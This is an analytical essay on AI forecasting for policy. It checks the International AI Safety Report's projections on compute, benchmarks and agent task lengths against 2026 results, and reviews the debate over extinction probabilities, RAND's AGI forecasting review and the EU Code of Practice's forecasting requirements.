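To choose a row, the writers would need to weigh investment, chip supply, regulation and the chance that AI speeds up its own development. More than 100 contributors might not agree on an exact figure, but they wouldn't need to, since anything from about 62% to 93% for the trend would give "likely" on the IPCC's scale. If they couldn't agree even on that, they could print "low confidence" and explain which factor divided them. Officials would learn more from that than from "if this trend continues", and someone could score the statement's accuracy in 2031.

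The same exercise works badly for loss of control. On the UK yardstick, everything from zero to 5% is a "remote chance", so risks of one in 20 and one in a million get the same label. If the harm is human extinction, a government would respond very differently to those two risks. The IPCC's lowest band stops at 1%, which only partly solves the problem. For risks like this, writers would do better to give the range of estimates as numbers, name the people who made them and state how little evidence there is.

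## How have the reports' projections held up?

Most of the reports' projections are for 2030, so nobody can score them yet. A few were for December 2026 or earlier, and AI has already reached some milestones projected for later dates. AI has usually done better on tests than the reports projected. The projections of computing power remain hard to check.

The International Report doesn't check its own record very closely. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developments had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the previous edition. But that edition allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, so almost any result would have been consistent with part of it. The statements in this table are easier to check.

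| Statement | Edition | Evidence | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest models will use about 100 times GPT-4's training compute by the end of 2026 | January 2025 | Trend | Unconfirmed; the largest public estimate is about 25 times |
| Training methods will be about 27 times as efficient by the end of 2026 | January 2025 | Trend | No reliable measurement |
| AI will score 55% on FrontierMath by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030 | February 2026 | Panel medians | AI passed both by summer 2026, on a corrected test |
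| Agents could finish software tasks of several hours, with 80% success, by 2027 | February 2026 | Trend | Probably true of test tasks by November 2026, but not of everyday work |
| AI can't solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | February 2026 | "Most experts agree" | False by May 2026 |
| AI can't carry out multi-day projects independently | February 2026 | "Most experts agree" | In doubt |
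| AI can't avoid false statements with very high reliability | February 2026 | "Most experts agree" | Still true |
| Software tasks of several days, training runs of 4 to 16 GW and 7.4% of US electricity for AI by 2030 | February 2026 | Trends and a panel median | Not yet due |

### Computing power

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the hundredfold increase projected in the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* means a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's public estimates, used about a quarter of that. This is about 25 times GPT-4's training compute, which would also fall short of the interim edition's lower figure of 40 times.

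The projection may still be right. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if compute grew fivefold a year, a developer would have used four times as much about ten months later. But outsiders can't tell whether any developer has.

The efficiency projection is even harder to check. It assumed a threefold improvement each year for three years, or 27-fold in total. The later edition's range of twofold to sixfold a year would give a total anywhere from 8-fold to 216-fold.

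In January 2025, the largest training run of 2030 was projected to need 1 to 5 GW of power. A year later, Bengio and colleagues put it at 4 to 16 GW. An official who had planned power lines around the first range would have needed three or four times the capacity. The new range may be better, but such a big revision in one year is a reason to treat it with caution.

### Mathematics scores

By summer 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 97.6% on the hardest tier. AI therefore passed the expert panel's median forecast for 2030 more than four years early, months after the International Report printed it.

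The test had changed in the meantime, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a new version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If none of the faulty problems could have been answered correctly, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version, and the panel's forecast of 75% could not have come true. The real effect was probably smaller, but forecasters had little chance of allowing for it. Epoch AI, which runs the test, wrote in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious.

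The corrections can't explain most of the improvement on the hardest tier. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the tier's 50 original problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the tier in early 2026. Even if all its correct answers were on the 31 unchanged problems, it had solved at most about 16% of them, far below Fable 5's 88%.

The panel's forecasts were also more accurate than the medians suggest, since 23% of its experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

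### Software tasks in tests and at work

Bengio and colleagues extended METR's seven-month doubling trend to tasks "lasting several hours by 2027". METR's November 2026 result was a task length of about a working week. That probably implies seven to ten hours at 80% success, so the projection came true early for test tasks.

The results are different for everyday work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March but still far below 80%. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

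Bengio and colleagues used "tasks" and "software projects" interchangeably. A minister who read "projects" would expect agents to finish several hours of a programmer's real work four times out of five, but OpenAI's figures suggest they can't do that yet.

### What most experts agreed AI couldn't do

The 2026 edition lists things AI couldn't do when it was written, so a fair test is how long each item stayed true. The item about mathematics stayed true for less than four months. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

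More results followed quickly. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

These results refute the claim that AI can't do such work, but they don't show how often it succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. The set was hard because Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, and all of them were still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved several others. But Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a fair complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, that people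 announce AI's successes and not its failures, which makes it impossible to work out a success rate.

The projection about multi-day projects is harder to judge. Results on METR's week-long tasks count against it, while OpenAI's figures for real work support it. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on multi-week projects with thousands of files, and found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than the model before it. These are Elo points, as in chess, which rank models against each other, so a higher score doesn't show whether a model would finish a project to an acceptable standard.

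False statements remain a problem. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. On OpenAI's own test, the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The tests measure different things, so the rates aren't comparable, but neither shows very high reliability. The list also includes household robots and languages with little text online, and none of these tests covers either.

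### Which OECD scenarios still fit

In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in mid-2030 can complete four-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. In METR's latest result, AI already has that success rate on tasks about ten times as long. AI progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the scenario describes.

The scenario in which progress slows also looks doubtful. It reaches 48 hours of work in mid-2030, and METR's results are already close to that. Progress in software would soon have to slow sharply for this scenario to be accurate.

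The two faster scenarios came closer, but both were too slow on this measure. The 137-minute horizon of 2025 would have reached only about 8 to 11 hours by November 2026 if it had doubled every seven months, or if each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last. Some of the difference may come from METR's new tasks, since the human completion times for most of them are estimates.

The acceleration scenario also requires AI to match people at most or all cognitive tasks, learn new skills as it works and pursue broad goals. Software and mathematics scores fit that scenario better than OpenAI's 46% does. For now, test results suggest faster progress than the scenario of continued progress describes, but that scenario fits the evidence from real work.

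### Which evidence did best

When projections of AI's performance on tests have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated progress. This was true of the FrontierMath medians, the projected date for hours-long software tasks, the claim about novel mathematics, and the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate of how fast cyber skills were growing, which the institute had to revise within three months. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

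Forecasts of other things don't all err in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed a survey about 2025 and found that forecasters had been about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The hundredfold projection for compute might turn out to be too high.

Panels seem to do well over short periods. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These forecasts were decent, given that the best FrontierMath score at the start of the year was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3.

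Trends and panels can be compared directly on when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The trend of task length doubling every seven months, starting from the International Report's figure of 30 minutes, gives May 2028. In June 2026, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. METR's results suggest that AI may reach this level in late 2026, so all three dates are probably too late. The trend did at least as well as either group, even though both had several more months of evidence.

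Expert consensus that isn't backed by a forecast or survey has the weakest record. The claim about novel mathematics failed within months. Many experts, including Bengio, had also thought AI couldn't do well on an abstract reasoning test until o3 did in December 2024. But the claim about false statements has held up.

There are too few cases to rank these methods with any confidence. Several of the cases are also not independent, because the same models raised FrontierMath scores, lengthened METR's time horizons and helped solve open problems. Progress was unusually fast in 2026, and if it slows in 2027, trend lines will overshoot and the cautious panels' forecasts will look more accurate.

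### How quickly the numbers go out of date

The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the effect of a delay is:

growth factor = 2 ^ (months elapsed / doubling time in months)

| Time since December 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (publication) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
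| 12 months (December 2026) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 14 months (a year after publication) | 4 times | 11.3 times |

Reports become outdated mainly because officials keep using each edition until the next one arrives. The two months before publication matter fairly little. After a year, a 30-minute horizon would have grown to about an hour and 40 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or to four hours if it doubled every four months.

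Delay can also leave a report with an outdated growth rate. METR published its shorter estimates of the recent doubling time in January 2026, too late for the edition to include them. Even a reader who updated the 30-minute figure using the printed seven-month doubling time would get between a sixth and a quarter of the length that METR's November results imply.

Writers can't avoid this delay, but they can reduce its harm. They could print each measurement with its date, along with the doubling time and its range, so that officials can estimate a current figure. They could also issue a short update whenever a new measurement falls outside that range.

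### A correct test score doesn't confirm a forecast of harm

The reports gave almost no dated forecasts of harm, so few such forecasts can be checked against what happened. How well the reports forecast test scores is a poor basis for judging their warnings, because many other things have to happen before a high score leads to harm.

In hacking, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. The company worried that models might have seen some of those weaknesses before, so it built a second version from weaknesses discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it. A correct forecast of the first score would have been a poor guide to performance on a very similar test, and even less of a guide to attacks on real companies.

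Besides skill, a real attack requires a motive, a way past the model's safeguards and a target that hasn't fixed the weakness. Defenders can also use the same model to find weaknesses first. A higher score could therefore be followed by either more or fewer successful attacks.

Even when a score is relevant, it may not settle much. A result should change someone's view of a risk according to this rule:

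new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the harm is coming / chance of the result if it isn't)

Suppose one expert sees a 20% chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack within five years, and another sees a 0.5% chance. If a high test score is equally likely whether or not the attack is coming, neither should change their estimate. If the score is twice as likely when the attack is coming, the first expert should move to 33% and the second to about 1%, which still leaves them far apart.

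The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 people in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so their scores give a government no reason to believe one group over the other when they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

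To test forecasts of harm, panels would have to forecast harm itself, such as the money people lose each year to voice-cloning scams, and someone would then have to count the losses. Bengio and colleagues report that such scams are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

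## Should forecasts count as evidence for AI policy?

Hardly anyone in this dispute rejects forecasts entirely. People who want governments to rely less on forecasts still accept those of test scores and economic effects, and their opponents admit that nobody can predict the year AI will match humans. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an estimated chance of catastrophe can justify restricting AI, and about how much harm a government must see before it acts.

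The camps also share members. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who have argued against using AI extinction probabilities in policy, are both listed as contributors to the February 2026 edition of the International Report. Their involvement makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between the report's writers and outsiders, though it doesn't mean they agree with everything in the report.

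### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the premise that a government owes a reason to the people it restricts. If it stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, it owes that reason to everyone who would have benefited from them. If the reason is a probability, the forecaster has to be able to explain where it came from, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, where nobody has to bet.

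Most risk estimates come from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but they think human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event to have a useful one.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and there is no comparable theory of either.

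That leaves judgement, and judgements vary widely. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

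An official might decide to trust whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on ordinary questions reveals very little about skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They then estimate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, where *e* is the lowest figure the other will give:

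logarithmic score: about 1 / e⁴ forecasts

Brier score: about 1 / e⁶ forecasts

The logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. When *e* is 0.01, the answers are about 100 million and one trillion forecasts.

These figures make the problem look worse than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the gap between their scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under either scoring rule. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, around 1,000 would be enough. A tournament of that size is possible, but its questions would have to be about things like bank failures and earthquakes, and someone who forecasts those well may still know nothing about AI catastrophe.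 The lack of similar cases is therefore a much better argument against relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe than the difficulty of scoring them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who find AI alarming are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. Forecasters who are unsure about a small risk also have a reason to round up, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

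### What forecasters reply

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) answered them a few weeks later. Molly Hickman worked at Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in forecasting, but her arguments don't depend on that. She points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, but in vaguer words.

In Hickman's main example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. This mistake in the example supports Hickman's case,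 because nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman also describes how Metaculus forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The community's estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while several news outlets were still publishing articles that said an invasion probably wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasters can weigh confusing news well, but weak evidence that they can forecast extinction, since countries have invaded their neighbours many times before and the question closed within about a year.

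Hickman's best reply concerns the policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. Their claim is also a forecast about an event with no precedent. If there is no sound basis for saying the risk is high, there is none for saying restrictions would raise it either. They could drop the claim and keep the rest of their argument, but their case against restrictions would then depend more on the burden of proof.

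Who bears that burden is open to dispute, and better forecasts wouldn't settle it. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. If a company's AI could kill people who never agreed to the risk, the government arguably owes those people a reason for allowing it, just as it owes the company a reason for a ban.

Two years later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead set out to test an assumption behind forecasts they doubt. They said that many forecasts of explosive progress assume AI will automate AI research. They announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and plan to test the assumption repeatedly by giving agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and his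 colleagues also think the gap is widening between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones.

This is more useful to a government than a general warning about bad numbers, because it identifies what the forecast depends on and measures it. But Kapoor and colleagues make forecasts too. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. They chose their priorities, including society's resilience to AI harms, partly because of these forecasts. The forecasts are harder to score because they have no percentages attached, which also makes them easier to defend.

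### Acting before anyone sees the harm

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. His request led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Narayanan and Bengio both reviewed a draft of the report. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, later wrote the STABL announcement with Kapoor and Narayanan.

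Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence for policy includes predictions as well as observed harms. They also accept modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with history, because the science of testing AI is much less mature than medicine, where officials can often wait for randomised trials. They don't support or oppose any particular law.

In a 2025 paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. This is the drawback of waiting in the evidence dilemma, and it can be large. If a harm doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, the harm will have grown 16-fold by the time the law passes. Companies also hold much of the evidence, so requiring proof before anyone may act gives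 them a reason not to look for it.

The historical examples behind these arguments help forecasters less than they first appear to. Casper and his colleagues cite tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Bommasani and colleagues cite consumer products, energy policy and the early internet, whose design shaped what governments could do decades later.

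By the mid-1960s, doctors had already linked smoking to lung cancer, but the tobacco industry disputed the link. That history is a good reason not to let companies set the standard of proof, but it has little to do with prediction because the harm was already visible. Climate change is a closer comparison to AI because scientists projected warming before most of it happened. However, their models were based on physics, so they were more like asteroid forecasts than guesses about AI.

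It is also easy to choose only warnings that came true. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but they didn't. To learn how often early warnings deserve action, researchers would have to count false alarms as well.

The policies in the California report withstand this objection because most of them would produce evidence. They include requirements for companies to publish safety information, whistleblower protections, outside testing, and a system for reporting harm after release. A government could adopt all of these without believing any estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are worthwhile even if that risk is negligible, and these seem to meet that standard.

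### The wrong thing to forecast

Officials can rely on an accurate forecast and still focus on the wrong problem. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology criticised the January 2025 edition of the International Report for treating safety mainly as a technical property of AI models. Dobbe works in system safety, which studies how accidents arise from interactions among machines, operators, managers and laws.

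Suppose two hospitals use the same AI model to read scans, but only one gives its doctors time to check the results. Patients in the other hospital are probably in more danger. A forecast of the model's test score wouldn't reflect that difference, because the score is the same in both hospitals.

Dobbe also faults the edition for not explaining how its writers chose which risks to include. The same complaint applies to forecasts. They tend to direct attention towards models because organisers choose the questions that panels answer, and it is easier to write a question about a mathematics test than one about overworked staff.

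System safety is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, though, because engineers normally list the hazards of a system whose purpose they know, and a chatbot can have thousands of purposes. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Officials who have to manage it anyway need some idea of which jobs it will soon be able to do, so that they can examine those workplaces first.

### What RAND found in the forecasting methods

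RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The review defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it. The review still contains at least one mistake. When discussing the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it uses an older survey's definition of human-level AI, which is much easier to meet than the one respondents saw.

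| Method | Weaknesses according to Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Wording changes answers by decades; experts may put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks |
| Platforms and markets | Questions need narrow definitions, which bring dates forward; few people will tie up money for decades |
| Models based on computing power | Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude; nobody has systematically replicated the main models |
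| Trend extrapolation | Misses breakthroughs and plateaus; developers may train for the tests |
| Investment by AI companies | Companies may spend because rivals do, and their spending and their forecasts reinforce each other |

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about AGI to three questions, one of which is whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough or new ideas are needed. They think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, if researchers test whether the models can handle truly unfamiliar problems.

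Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will change the economy once it is capable enough. Factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began adopting electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The last question is how fast AI will improve after it matches people. If AI does most AI research, years of progress might fit into months, unless scarce chips or slow experiments limit it. The most informative measurement would be the share of AI research that AI does, but AI companies keep most of that data private.

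Sarma and colleagues then rate how robust each kind of evidence is. They rate investment, trends in computing power and the general movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates as "high", and specific dates and economic forecasts as "low". They do not rate the probability of catastrophe.

The "high" rating for earlier dates is generous. The ratings are supposed to reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, markets and models as independent methods, but they also warn that shared social networks and incentives can produce shared errors. Forecasters also often rely on the same evidence, as some of the expert panel did with METR's trend. The shift to earlier dates across all three methods after ChatGPT was therefore probably closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

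Their proposals are more convincing. They want tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters build a track record before their longer-term forecasts can be checked. In a trial of this idea, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did in the second year, although machine learning researchers had improved by then. Nobody yet knows how much success at one-year forecasts should increase trust in a forecast for 2040.

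They propose adversarial checks for models of AGI. Outside teams would rebuild the main models, vary each assumption, develop rival models and look for ways the predictions could fail. The most influential of these models, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, gave a median date of about 2050. Later analyses with newer data moved it to around 2030. An outside team could have told officials in advance which assumptions would shift the date by 20 years.

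Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A forecast that the chance of a disaster is 20% without a safety law and 12% with it would help an official choose a policy, while the 20% figure alone gives little help. However, forecasters would need even more evidence to estimate the difference.

### Four kinds of claim

The arguments on both sides depend on what a forecaster is predicting. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections barely apply to forecasts of computing power, since researchers have years of measurements and can check the result. The EU's AI Act shows why lawmakers need such forecasts. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few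 years. They had assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so a simple growth curve was enough to show that the threshold needed attention.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because forecasters' success in predicting earlier milestones is some evidence of skill in predicting later ones. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that agents might complete week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent pace continued, and METR's test results reached about that length in November. But it is hard to tell what such results mean outside the test. For example, a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 had a forecast of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it almost useless for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

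The objections are much stronger for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Policy is very sensitive to this date. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should treat early arrival as a contingency to plan for, as defence planners do with a war they consider unlikely. That seems right for staff, testing and emergency plans, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide whether to rebuild the tax system by 2032.

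Estimates of the probability of catastrophe have neither similar cases nor a tested theory behind them, so the 2024 critique applies to them in full. Errors in these estimates also matter more because the possible harm is so large. With eight billion people at risk, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. No forecaster can show which probability is closer to the truth, though the difference could determine whether halting AI development seems justified.

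Casper's argument about delay doesn't solve that problem, but it does show that "no evidence yet" is a poor reason to do nothing, because a government can't wait to observe an extinction. Even the lower figure would justify a good deal of testing and preparation. A government that wants to go further and ban something should have more evidence than a median estimate, such as tests in which a model helped novices with dangerous work.

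### The EU asks developers for dates

European rules already give forecasts a formal role. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to a written plan for managing severe risks, and the plan must include forecasts.

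Companies set their own "risk tiers" for these risks. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin when a model can guide a novice through making a known virus. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainty.

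The European Commission text comes close to creating a legal duty to forecast, but companies can choose not to sign it. Signatories have to forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but they don't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The text cites the precautionary principle and tells them to consider extrapolations of AI research and adoption when they identify risks. It also lets them use surveys and combined forecasts, although Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore averages from surveys of researchers.

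Developers are well placed to make these estimates because they know how large their next training run will be and how their unreleased models perform. But they also have reasons to bias their estimates. Predicting an early date may impress investors, and predicting a late one may postpone questions about whether safeguards are ready. Each company also defines its own tiers, so it has some control over whether its forecast comes true.

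Regulators could still learn a lot from the estimates by tracking their accuracy. Companies have to record how and why they change their plans, so the EU's AI Office could compare each estimated date with what happened and see which companies repeatedly misjudge their own models. It could also put the same questions to an independent panel. If a company expected to reach a tier in 2029 and the panel expected 2027, the office would have good reason to ask for the company's test results now.
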